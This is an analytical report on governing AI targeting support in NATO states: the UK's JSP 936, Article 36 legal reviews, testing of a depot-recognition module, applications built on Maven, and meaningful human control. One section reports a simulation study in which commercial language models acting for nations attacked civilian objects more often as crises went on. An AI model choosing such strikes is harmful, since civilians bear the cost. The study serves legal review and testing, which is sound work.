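The ministry's position on explanation is less satisfactory for targeting. It accepts that explaining an individual output may be impossible, but argues that tests can still reveal a system's overall performance and risk. Such tests are a sensible basis for deciding whether to buy the system, but a validation board has to decide about a single target, such as a warehouse. The board cannot use an overall success rate to determine whether the system is wrong about that building.

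### The officers who accept the risk

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from one organisation to another, such as from developers to the forces that will use it, the receiving officer must "understand and accept the risk". The officer must also be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy, which would include an American platform in a British headquarters. Every year, the organisation's executive board sends a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent under-secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. The arrangement is in operation, since the officers have issued their own report, the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

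The senior officer is accountable for putting a ranking tool into service with certain known weaknesses, while the commander who approves a strike is accountable for that attack. This division is useful because it makes someone accountable for the earlier decision, which neither NATO's principles nor its targeting doctrine does. It works only if the commander learns of the weaknesses the officer accepted. JSP 936 addresses this by requiring models to come with information on their known errors and assumptions.

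Who must approve a project depends on its ethical risk. Projects with minor or moderate risks are approved within the organisation that runs them. Those with major risks go to bodies such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments, and those with severe or critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI "in kinetic effects", meaning physical force, merits special attention. It is unclear whether this includes software that only recommends what to attack.

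The UK Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval required on the risk that would remain with all safeguards "in place and working as intended". For targeting software, the main safeguard is usually a person who checks the output. A team could rate the risk from its ranking tool as severe without that check but moderate with it, and so keep the approval within its own organisation. But automation bias can stop this check from working as intended. The moderate rating would be sound only if the team had tested how well analysts catch the tool's mistakes.

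The consequences of non-compliance fall mainly on the system, and the governance provisions set no penalty for an officer who accepts a risk carelessly. If ethical risks are unacceptable, the ministry must halt development or use until people can manage them. It must also withdraw an operational system for review if the system behaves outside acceptable bounds. The rules allow more latitude for lesser shortfalls, where teams that cannot meet a requirement must understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry describes the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools were still in development in 2024.

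### British targeting plans

These rules will soon have to govern the Digital Targeting Web, a large programme to connect British sensors, headquarters and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster. POST, the office that briefs the British Parliament on science and technology, reported in 2026 that the government had announced £1 billion for it, with a first version due in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. POST describes it as a decision support system for human operators. In one of its two hypothetical examples, people at a headquarters confirm a threat from drones and order a jet to shoot them down. In the other, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position and the system matches the tank to the best nearby weapon. The second example mentions a commander who learns that the drone is available, but it does not mention a decision to attack. The example is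 brief, but it shows how easily a description of the process can omit that step.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets more explicit requirements for industry. Software must automatically identify targets from all available sources and present them to users. Machine learning would rank targets by risk and mission objectives, and human operators would then validate the output against the rules of engagement. One guiding principle, "Assume automation; prove trust", calls for operations at machine speed with explainable outputs and audit trails that nobody can alter.

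For AI in the targeting cycle, the ministry also requires that people remain "in the loop". This is stricter than context-appropriate involvement because it places a human inside the process each time. However, the same sentence describes the humans as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The drafters almost certainly meant the AI, but the literal wording reverses the roles, and companies will be designing software from this text. Elsewhere the ministry asks industry how to present "an assured and auditable record of the digital decision chain", so in 2026 it was still looking for a way to document who or what had shaped a decision.

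The web's structure may also make JSP 936 hard to apply. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the web as a broad framework for joining up separate targeting capabilities, with no single product at its centre. It is harder for a senior officer to accept the risk of a chain in which one company's software detects the warehouse, another's links it to lorries and a third's ranks it than to accept the risk of a single product. JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that spread between systems and senior officers to keep track of risks from other projects, but none of those officers is clearly responsible for the combined result.

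Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies contracted to develop "decision-supporting capabilities" for the Army's Project Asgard, which is part of the programme. The outlet called them autonomous targeting systems and reported critics' warnings that faster targeting would lead to more civilian deaths. The label matters because British ministers usually give their assurances about autonomous weapons.

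In May 2026 the Financial Times published *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, a harder test of those assurances. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, responded that Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and would stick to them. But the newspaper noted that the 2022 policy does not rule out AI in weapons and calls for context-appropriate human involvement. That phrase does not plainly require a person to approve each strike, so the military's idea could be compatible with the minister's promise.

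Critics have since turned to the programme's safeguards. The campaign group Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has given a new taskforce £100 million to speed up AI adoption, with exemptions from "standard financial and procedural controls", and that an AI Expert Advisory Group has replaced the ministry's panel on AI ethics. The exemptions could matter a great deal for targeting software if the approvals in JSP 936 count as procedural controls, but much less if the exemptions cover only purchasing rules.

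*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) called for firmer limits in October, after a new government had reaffirmed its predecessor's ambitions. A month later, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticised the plans over human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The last criticism bears directly on JSP 936, because its risk ratings depend on evidence of what goes wrong, and the ministry cannot learn whether its safeguards work if it does not count the civilians it harms.

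### France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada have also committed to NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which do not set any sanction or specify who must sign off. Any stricter rule has to come from national policy. All four have ratified Additional Protocol I, so its rules on precautions and on reviewing new weapons bind them as treaty law.

The Netherlands has been especially active in diplomacy. In 2023 its foreign ministry launched an international commission, GC REAIM, which published its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The report offers strategic guidance to governments in general, but it is not Dutch policy and does not bind Dutch commanders. National rules are likely to matter more as European governments move away from Palantir, because each government will have to check that its new software is fit for use.

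| Country and rule | Phrase for the human role | Does it cover decision support? | Who must sign? | What follows non-compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Only if the software is part of a weapon system, though the 2020 principles apply more widely | Three senior officials, twice, for most autonomous weapons; no senior review for decision support | Without approval, the department may not develop or field the weapon; no penalty for individuals |
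| United Kingdom: JSP 936 | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Yes, by name | Depends on the remaining ethical risk, up to ministers; a senior officer accepts the risk when a system changes hands | The ministry must halt a system with unacceptable risks; other shortfalls need a risk assessment and a plan |
| France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada: NATO's principles, as a minimum | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" | Yes, as with all AI | Nobody in particular | No sanction in the principles |

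The last row shows the minimum that these four countries share, and their national policies may go well beyond it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the American, British and NATO wordings and concludes that the policies are worded differently but rest on the same body of law. That is broadly right for the conduct of a strike but less true of the work beforehand, where a ranking tool has an accountable owner under the British rule and may not be covered by the American directive at all.

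### The principle of humanity

These texts barely address one element of the law, the principle of humanity, which limits suffering in war and protects life and human dignity. No treaty defines it, although treaties have invoked the "laws of humanity" since the nineteenth century, partly to prevent armies from assuming that anything not forbidden is allowed. Many lawyers treat the principle as a foundation for interpreting every more specific rule, while others regard it as a moral consideration with little legal force of its own.

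NATO's AI strategy and Directive 3000.09 do not mention the principle. Neither does the Blueprint for Action on military AI, which 61 states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed in Seoul in 2024. These documents refer to humanitarian law or the law of war as a whole. JSP 936 comes closer with its principle of human-centricity, which requires a team to assess how a system affects everyone involved. The UK Ministry of Defence explicitly includes civilians and "targets of military action" among them.

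The argument for naming humanity as a principle is that AI makes it harder to uphold in a way that older tools did not. A man near the warehouse may enter the process as a pattern of phone signals and movements, and the officer who approves the strike may do little more than confirm a score. The principle protects the man's standing as a person and the officer's role in making a moral choice, and both are then lost. The argument against is that distinction, proportionality and precaution already put humanity into practice, and it is not obvious what further duty naming it would create. Software can also serve the principle, for example by warning that families have begun to use the road past the warehouse.

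The omission probably matters most when a force sets priorities. It can obey every specific rule and still spend money on finding targets faster that it could have spent on finding civilians. The official vision for the British targeting web lists accuracy, precision, speed and resilience as its aims and does not mention civilians, though accuracy may well spare them.

### Flexible wording and its critics

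Governments have reasons for choosing words such as "appropriate". The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it argues, compliance depends on how a system does something, and choices at any point in the system's life can make the same concept succeed or fail. The American exemptions from senior review rest on a similar idea. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has seconds to act and aims at objects, while a headquarters studying a warehouse has days and may kill people who live nearby. A rule requiring the same human involvement in both cases would either endanger the ship or give the people near the warehouse far too little protection.

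Diplomacy may also help explain why the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" survived the 2023 revision intact. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Changing it would have signalled to other countries that this position had changed.

Critics object that these rules are too unclear for anyone to break. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive recognises the value of human judgement, but called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up its ambiguities. Drone Wars UK's *UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system* described the British phrase as "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Concern now extends beyond weapons that fire themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing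 for diplomats, warned that armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians.

The critics' objection is too strong for the rules as a whole but largely right about the moment of decision. An American official who fielded an autonomous weapon without the required signatures or a waiver would be in breach, as would a British project that never identified its senior officer, and an auditor could find evidence of either failure. But an officer who approves forty warehouses in ten minutes may have complied with every procedural rule, and neither "appropriate" nor "context-appropriate" sets a standard for showing that the officer's judgement fell short.

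A government could set different standards of human involvement for a ship under attack and a headquarters with days to spare, and still fix each one in advance. JSP 936 already obliges British projects to describe the human involvement in every agreed context of use, but it does not require details such as how many nominations one officer may approve in an hour or which evidence the officer must open first. Including such details would give the British standard specific terms that people could breach.

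## Reviewing and testing a system before it is used

Before its forces rely on targeting software, a state can find out how often the software is wrong through technical tests and a legal review. Unless someone knows this error rate, it makes little sense to limit how many of the software's nominations one officer may approve in an hour. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of every new weapon, means or method of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes software that only advises.

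### What Article 36 requires

When a state that has joined the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 requires the state to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. A review can therefore approve the weapon, means or method, approve it with conditions, or reject it.

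The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states to protect people in armed conflict, published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Under the guide, reviewers first look for specific bans, such as those on poison and blinding lasers. If they find none, they ask whether forces could use the item in line with general rules such as distinction and proportionality. They assess its normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse.

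That limit is hard to apply to decision support. An analyst who accepts every nomination without looking at the evidence is misusing the software. But if tests show that busy analysts regularly do this, it is part of the expected use, and reviewers would have to take it into account.

Reviewers also have to look beyond humanitarian law. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of AI used to monitor densely populated cities for threats. Reviewers in Europe may have to test such a system against the right to privacy, although lawyers dispute how far that right applies abroad and in war.

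Article 36 does not specify who carries out the review. The ICRC reads it as requiring a formal, standing procedure. Most states that have such a procedure put it under their defence ministry. Buchan thinks an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser could carry out the review, but doubts that people in the field could do it properly for AI. They would need to know several bodies of law and understand how the developers trained the model and what the test results mean.

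A state that buys a system must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the vendor or another state. The United Kingdom reviews equipment even when another country's forces already use it. If Article 36 covers Maven, Poland needs its own review of the version it has bought. The ICRC guide calls for such a review before the buyer signs the contract.

### Which allies the duty binds

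All of NATO's 32 members except the United States and Türkiye are parties to the Protocol. The US Department of Defense reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and the US government has said it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Buchan names only the United States and Israel as non-parties known to carry out reviews, which suggests that Türkiye has no publicly known practice.

Many parties to the Protocol may not comply with its review requirement. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. With so few known to do so, it is hard to argue that customary international law requires reviews from states that have not joined.

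The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind every NATO member, require states to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The ICRC derives a similar duty to review new weapons from this obligation. Buchan partly agrees, but argues that this duty would require a review only before a force fields the weapon, and only for compliance with humanitarian law. Under Article 36, the review must start earlier, when a state first studies the weapon, and cover all the international law that binds the state.

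NATO is not a state and cannot be a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 did not oblige NATO's communications agency to review Maven before buying it. Any duty to review falls on the member states. The article's wording does not make clear whether a state "adopts" a system when its officers start using it at an alliance headquarters.

### Is advice a means or method of warfare?

Lawyers broadly agree that the review of a weapon should cover software that forms part of it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, have said that reviewers of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor installed in it. Lawyers disagree about software at a headquarters that finds or ranks targets for people to consider. Blanchard and Bruun note that states and experts have yet to address this issue systematically, and Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*,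 find no global consensus.

On the narrow view, software that only informs people is not a means or method of warfare. The Protocol does not define either term, and lawyers long treated "means" as another word for weapons. Unlike a bomb, a list that includes the suspected missile warehouse cannot destroy it. Before an attack, a commander has to verify the target and can consult a legal adviser, so the law already provides a check when someone decides to cause harm.

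The narrow view also gives reviewers a workable limit on what they must examine. Radios, maps and spreadsheets all help a force choose targets, and having to review all such tools would overwhelm the small offices that do this work. Some of the review rules also make little sense for a ranked list of targets, since a ranking cannot cause unnecessary suffering as a poisoned bullet can.

American practice fits this view. The United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems". A 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to the weapon and those components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which a ranking tool on a headquarters server does not have.

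On the wide view, software that is integral to choosing targets needs a review because it changes what a force attacks. The best argument for this view is that Article 36 is meant to find legal problems before anyone uses a new item in war. A guided bomb that has passed its review will hit the building whose coordinates it receives, but the force relies on intelligence to know whether that building holds missiles or flour, and software increasingly produces that intelligence. A reviewer with several months can discover that a model does badly on snow-covered roofs, which a commander with ten minutes to decide cannot do.

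Supporters of the wide view disagree about which word in Article 36 applies. Buchan relies on "means", which on one common definition includes non-weapon equipment that has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". That definition would cover Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants, and Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures, even though people make the final decisions. It would not cover software for navigation or mapping terrain.

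The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies on the word "method" to include AI that influences how forces use their weapons. A post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2022) would drop the term "weapons review" and have states review "technologies of warfare" instead.

Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, has proposed a more detailed test, which Trabucco and Larsen summarise. Its criteria are whether a system could make it harder for a state to obey humanitarian law, is integral to military decisions, produces intelligence that commanders can act on, and is intended by its makers to have direct or indirect effects on the battlefield. A tool that marks a moving vehicle as hostile would pass this test, but a map display probably would not.

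Such tests partly answer the worry that every radio and spreadsheet would need a review, but the boundary remains unclear. Buchan places terrain maps outside the duty, yet planners may use one to estimate how a blast will spread. A more serious weakness of the narrow view is that it relies on the commander's judgement as the safeguard, when poor decision support is likely to distort that judgement. The purpose of Article 36 therefore favours reviewing software that identifies, nominates or ranks targets. Its text does not clearly require such a review, and state practice provides little evidence because governments usually keep their reviews secret.

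The rules that reviewers apply would also need adjusting. In a normal weapons review, much of the assessment of distinction and proportionality must be left to the commander who knows the situation. Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that for AI used in targeting, the review itself must assess compliance with targeting law. This partly answers the objection that the rules make little sense for a list, because reviewers can check whether a ranking tool treats buildings of doubtful status as military, or whether it gives users the information they need to judge civilian harm.

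### Review as a matter of policy

A government can avoid the dispute over whether Article 36 covers decision support systems by reviewing them as a matter of policy, as the United States already does with weapons. Trabucco and Larsen similarly propose that states could add a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. They also object that Klonowska overlooks procurement, during which a military would test a machine-learning system extensively before accepting it.

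Testing systems during procurement is probably the most practical course, since NATO is unlikely to agree on a definition of "means" of warfare when two of its members are not parties to Additional Protocol I. But procurement tests cannot replace legal review. They establish whether a product meets its specification, and the specification itself may be unlawful. Governments can also waive a policy more easily than a treaty, and Trabucco and Larsen note that some have changed their procurement procedures to keep up with AI, largely out of public view.

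States' published statements about their reviews do little to clarify whether they cover software that advises a headquarters. The Danish military manual covers weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems. The United Kingdom stated in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to another review. Neither source mentions advisory software. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures, and in 2022 Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and three partners outside NATO proposed a set of good practices. Parties to the Protocol may ask one another how they conduct reviews, but they do not have to disclose their findings.

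### A review of a target-recognition module

Suppose an allied government wants to buy a module that finds probable missile depots in satellite images. A review of the module could follow the same steps as a review of a weapon.

Reviewers start with a technical description of the system and a statement of its intended use. A usable statement might be that the system marks buildings in open farmland that may hold missiles, and that an analyst then compares each one with other intelligence, whereas "supports targeting" would be too vague. The statement has to include the analyst because the system would need much stricter conditions if its marks went directly to the board that validates targets.

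Reviewers also need to know what the developers counted as a depot when they labelled the training images. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a panel at which Neil Davison of the ICRC warned against confusing an algorithm's output with a legal judgement. Software can recognise the shape of a tank without establishing that attacking it would be lawful at that moment. Davison also described software that learns to pick out men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. Those features are not a lawful basis for an attack, so the software could score perfectly in a test and still apply an unlawful rule.

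Testers next need images that the developers did not use for training and that resemble what staff will see in an operation. A test using only depots and empty fields would overstate the module's accuracy, because the hard cases are grain stores, workshops and warehouses with lorries outside. Enemies will also try to deceive the module. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military transport, and reviewers could ask for similar tests with disguised buildings. The ICRC guide recommends giving reviewers the power to order any test they need, so that they do not depend on the vendor's results.

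Good test results may not show that a system is reliable, because developers often cannot explain why a neural network produces a particular output. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a system's success in telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Similarly, a system trained to identify depots might learn to rely on fresh tyre tracks in the training images, then fail when rain has washed the tracks away.

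Reviewers then have to estimate the errors. The module can miss a real depot, which leaves the enemy with its missiles, or mark a civilian building, which may lead to civilian deaths. An average score hides the difference, so reviewers need separate figures for the two errors, preferably for each type of building and season. (How many marked buildings really are depots also depends on how rare depots are.)

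The law does not set an acceptable error rate. At the panel that Woodcock recorded, Klonowska asked what level of accuracy is sufficient, and compared with what. Klonowska pointed out that the designers will have to decide if nobody else does. It is reasonable to compare the module with analysts doing the same work without it. Testers should also measure how accurate analysts are when they use the module, because they may catch most of its false marks or hardly any.

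Suppose the module does well in farmland in summer but poorly in towns and in snow. Reviewers could approve it for open country without snow and require a second source that has not passed through the same model. They could also rule it out for dynamic targeting, where analysts might not have time to check its marks. Buchan describes a similar case, in which an armed autonomous vehicle is accurate at low speed in good weather but much less accurate at high speed in bad weather, and the reviewer gives commanders a checklist. Australia's wording for such cases is that a system is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

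The ICRC guide recommends writing these limits into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. In a NATO operation, the targeting annex would be an obvious place for them. Trabucco and Larsen also want Danish commanders to receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to act as a reasonable commander would. Building some limits into the software, so that the module cannot process images of towns, would be safer still, since analysts under pressure may forget what the annex says. If no set of limits is good enough, the reviewers should refuse approval. The ICRC finds it difficult to justify a purchase made without their consent.

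### Which updates need a new review

The approval covers the version of the module that was tested, and software changes far more often than bombs. The ICRC guide calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon, when new evidence emerges about its performance, or when the state joins a treaty that affects it. Buchan would require a new review after a material change to the system or any change in the state's legal obligations, but rejects reviewing AI continuously throughout its life. Australia has moved towards continuous review for autonomous weapons.

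The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for lessons about AI in reviews of cyber weapons because both are digital tools. In Buchan's example, software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if programmers alter it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if it is made lighter to save fuel.

Applied to the depot module, a test of material change might give these results.

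| Change | Likely effect | New legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| New menus and colours | None on which buildings it marks | No, unless the new layout hides uncertainty from analysts |
| Retraining on recent images of the same kind of depot | Errors may rise or fall | Only if new tests show a significant difference |
| A lower score for marking a building | More false marks | Yes |
| Use in towns or in another region | The old tests no longer apply | Yes |
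| A new type of target, such as command posts | New definition and new errors | Yes |
| Marks go directly to a weapon's fire control | Analysts lose time to check, and the module may become part of a weapon system | Yes |
| The enemy starts disguising depots | The module performs worse although its code is unchanged | Yes, because there is new evidence |

Lowering the score is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the model. An officer may lower it in the settings within seconds, and the module will then mark buildings that it left unmarked when the reviewers approved it. A review that records the model's version number but not its settings would not show the change.

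Changes in the enemy's behaviour are harder still to deal with, because no update alerts anyone to them. The ICRC's 2025 submission warns that training data can quickly lose value once a conflict begins, because each side changes its tactics to surprise the other. A model may then need to be re-evaluated or retrained.

The disagreement between Buchan and Australia is smaller in practice if testing and legal review follow different schedules. Engineers could test the module every week, or after every update, against a fixed set of images and a sample of new ones. Lawyers would need to review it again only if the results fell outside the range they had approved or if someone changed the intended use. This requires reviewers to define that range at the start and a person with the authority to switch the module off when results fall outside it.

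### Applications that users build on Maven

The depot module has a well-defined use, as NATO's reliability principle requires, but users of Maven Smart System NATO keep finding new uses for it. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), Colonel Arnel David of Task Force Maven said users had built fewer than 50 applications, and he expected to have "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. The task force had also integrated 15 existing systems in less than a year and was about to announce ten prototypes from companies across Europe.

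It is unclear what a reviewer should examine in such a system. The platform as a whole is the easiest object to define, and NATO has already accredited it for security. But a legal review at that level would miss the tools people build on the platform. A platform that stores images securely can still run a tool that is bad at finding depots.

Reviewing each application would be more informative but much slower. A person can build an application in far less time than a committee of lawyers, engineers and intelligence officers needs to examine it. If hundreds of people are building applications, a rule that each one must wait for a full review would either end the experiment or, more likely, be ignored.

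People can also start using an application for a new purpose without changing its code. Suppose a logistics officer builds one that counts lorries at warehouses to predict the enemy's fuel needs. An intelligence analyst notices that the busiest warehouses are often depots, sorts the list by traffic and starts nominating targets from the top. Buchan considers a comparable case, in which a state develops surveillance software for its police and later decides that it would be useful in war. The duty to review begins when the state identifies the military use. By the same reasoning, the lorry counter should go to reviewers once somebody wants to use it for targeting.

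A sensible arrangement would sort applications by what they do. Those that identify, nominate or rank targets, or estimate civilian harm, would need a full review before use. Builders of other applications would register a short description listing the model, data sources and permitted uses. The platform could help enforce this. David called it the alliance's most advanced for managing access and permissions, and the same controls might be able to stop an unapproved application from adding to a target list.

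Even careful reviews of individual applications can miss problems that arise when one application feeds another. The ICRC warns in its submission that when several decision-support systems contribute to one process, an error in one can spread through the whole process. Testers therefore need to run connected applications together, and a small change in one could require retesting the others.

NATO may already have an internal procedure for reviewing and testing systems before use. In AFCEA's account, David spoke about security accreditation, access controls and online training for builders, but not about a legal or performance check on each application. The certification standard that NATO's review board began in 2023 could provide such a check. Armed forces already have the necessary methods. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* asks why militaries apply established engineering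 practices less to AI decision support than to conventional weapons. One reason may be that users value Maven because they can build on it quickly, and every test slows them down.

### Testing language models on the law of targeting

Large language models are even harder to review against a defined use, because staff can ask them almost anything. One way to test them is to place them in many simulated crises and record what they choose to attack. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, did this with three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The models acted for nations in 90 simulations across three regions, choosing actions over a series of turns.

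Drinkall measured how often the models attacked civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. The study also used a simulated casualty value to compare the models' tolerance for harm to non-combatants.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90. The mean casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the study, this mean rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

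Because the rise came during a crisis, a reviewer who asked a model a single legal question, or stopped the simulation early, would have seen the models at their most restrained. The difference between models also matters for re-review. Maven can run models from several suppliers, including Meta, and replacing one with another may look like a routine technical change. On these figures, the change could greatly alter which targets the software proposes. Drinkall describes selecting a model as a choice about acceptable legal and moral risk.

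The results do not show how often a headquarters using such a model would strike civilians. The models acted for whole nations, with no analyst or legal adviser to reject their choices. They were also ordinary commercial models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. A real targeting tool could check each proposal against the no-strike list, which would remove some of the worst errors but not those involving unlisted civilian buildings.

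The study is also out of date as a guide to particular products, because all three models are old by the standards of late 2026 and their successors may be better or worse at complying with the law. It is unclear whether anyone has published the same test on current models. Drinkall designed the benchmark to be reproducible, so a defence ministry could run it on any model it was considering and again after every update.

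For decision support, the ministry would also need tests closer to an analyst's daily work. It could give the model a file on the suspected depot in which a satellite image suggests missiles and a recent delivery record suggests flour. Testers would see whether the model reports the contradiction or just recommends the warehouse as a target.

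## Deciding which judgements stay with people

A language model that does well on such a test will flag that the satellite image and the delivery record disagree. Someone still has to decide what the disagreement means and whether to attack the warehouse despite it. Keeping such decisions with people is usually called meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system to be fairly held responsible for what follows. The concept comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and needs some changes to fit software that only gives advice.

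### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". In a November 2013 memorandum for diplomats discussing conventional weapons in Geneva, the group argued that control over weapons and responsibility for the consequences are fundamental to governing the use of force. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the worry at the time was that fully autonomous weapons could operate over a wide area for long periods without a human supervisor.

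The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is needed because people almost always have some control over a weapon. An officer who launches a weapon with no idea what it will attack controls it in the sense of deciding whether to launch it, but it would hardly be fair to blame that officer for each thing it hits.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when they do. Software that kept the warehouse on its list after analysts learned that families were sheltering there would fail this condition. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and bears moral responsibility for it. The software would fail this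 condition if nobody at the headquarters or the supplier answered for the warehouse being on the list.

A NATO exploratory team took a more practical approach, describing six dimensions of control, which Boardman and McNeish set out. Two concern power (freedom to choose among courses of action, and the ability to change what the system does) and one concerns time. The other three are understanding the situation, understanding the system, and being able to predict how it will behave. Each is a matter of degree, so a person may have plenty of time but very little understanding. All six describe what a person can do and none covers responsibility, so a headquarters could score well on all of them and still have nobody who answers for the result.

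### Why states disagree on it

Governments object to the phrase "meaningful human control" partly because it is unclear, and several states have said so in United Nations talks. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) finds that this lack of clarity limits the phrase's usefulness in law and policy. A treaty that banned weapons without meaningful human control would ban very different things depending on how readers interpreted the phrase.

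Governments also want control for different reasons. Boardman and a colleague separate meaningful control, which serves law and ethics, from effective control, which serves military performance. The two often coincide, since hitting the wrong building creates a legal problem and wastes a weapon. They can also conflict, for example when a ship is under missile attack and nobody has time to approve each shot. A government that values autonomous systems for their ability to work through communications jamming has a further reason to resist the phrase "meaningful control", since others could read it as requiring a live link to an operator.

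Diplomats and researchers have therefore tried many substitutes, putting "substantive", "sufficient" or "appropriate" in front of "judgment", "involvement", "supervision" or "agency". The American and British phrases are two of the results. The choice of noun matters because "control" suggests that a person can change what the machine does, whereas a person can exercise judgement just once, before launch, and involvement may have ended years earlier in a laboratory. Among the adjectives, "meaningful" implies a minimum, but "appropriate" could in some circumstances mean very little human action.

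### When the software only advises

Controlling a weapon means influencing what a machine does, but with decision support the concern is how the software influences the person. Users always have complete control in one sense, because the software does nothing until a person acts on it and a commander can ignore its recommendations. Experts at a 2023 panel discussed how decision support can erode human control and change the place of human decision-making, according to the panel's report, published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law.

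The six dimensions still help, but each of them leads to a different question.

| Dimension | For a weapon that hunts tanks | For software that lists suspected depots |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the commander use something else, or not attack? | Can users see the buildings the software left out, or only accept and reject those on the list? |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Can somebody limit its area or stop it? | Can users change the score for marking a building, or remove a faulty source? |
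| Time | Is there time to stop it before it fires? | Is there time to open the evidence behind each entry? |
| Understanding of the situation | Does the commander know who else is in the area? | Does the user know anything about the warehouse that did not come through the software? |
| Understanding of the system | Does the operator know what its sensors confuse with tanks? | Does the user know that the model does badly in snow? |
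| Prediction | Can the operator foresee what it will attack? | Can the user foresee which buildings it will wrongly mark or miss? |

Decision support has its greatest effect on a commander's understanding of the situation. A commander who sends out a tank-hunting weapon can check the area with drones, patrols and intelligence reports, none of which depend on the weapon. With decision support, the commander may learn about the area from the software itself. An officer could know every setting in the program and still have no independent reason to doubt its description of a warehouse.

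The power to reject a target is easy to provide, since any approval screen has a button for it. That power proves little, because whether a person has grounds to use it depends on the evidence, the time available and what they already knew.

### NATO's research on control

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), which coordinates research among the allies, has studied the subject through its Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel. After the exploratory team, the panel organized a workshop (HFM-322), a four-year task group (HFM-330) and a symposium (HFM-377). HFM-330 included researchers from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Sweden and Australia.

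The task group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, is dated December 2025. NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). The group treats control as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the people, software, procedures and organisation together, rather than as a simple attribute of an operator or a machine. In its view, control needs work at every phase of a system's life.

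On this view, control over the warehouse's nomination depends on whoever picked the training images, on the officer who set the score at which the software marks a building, and on a staffing plan that leaves the analyst time to look. It also depends on whether a captain can tell a colonel that the list is wrong. A skilled analyst with good software may lack control because two colleagues are ill and the queue is long. Studying only the analyst or only the software would not reveal this problem.

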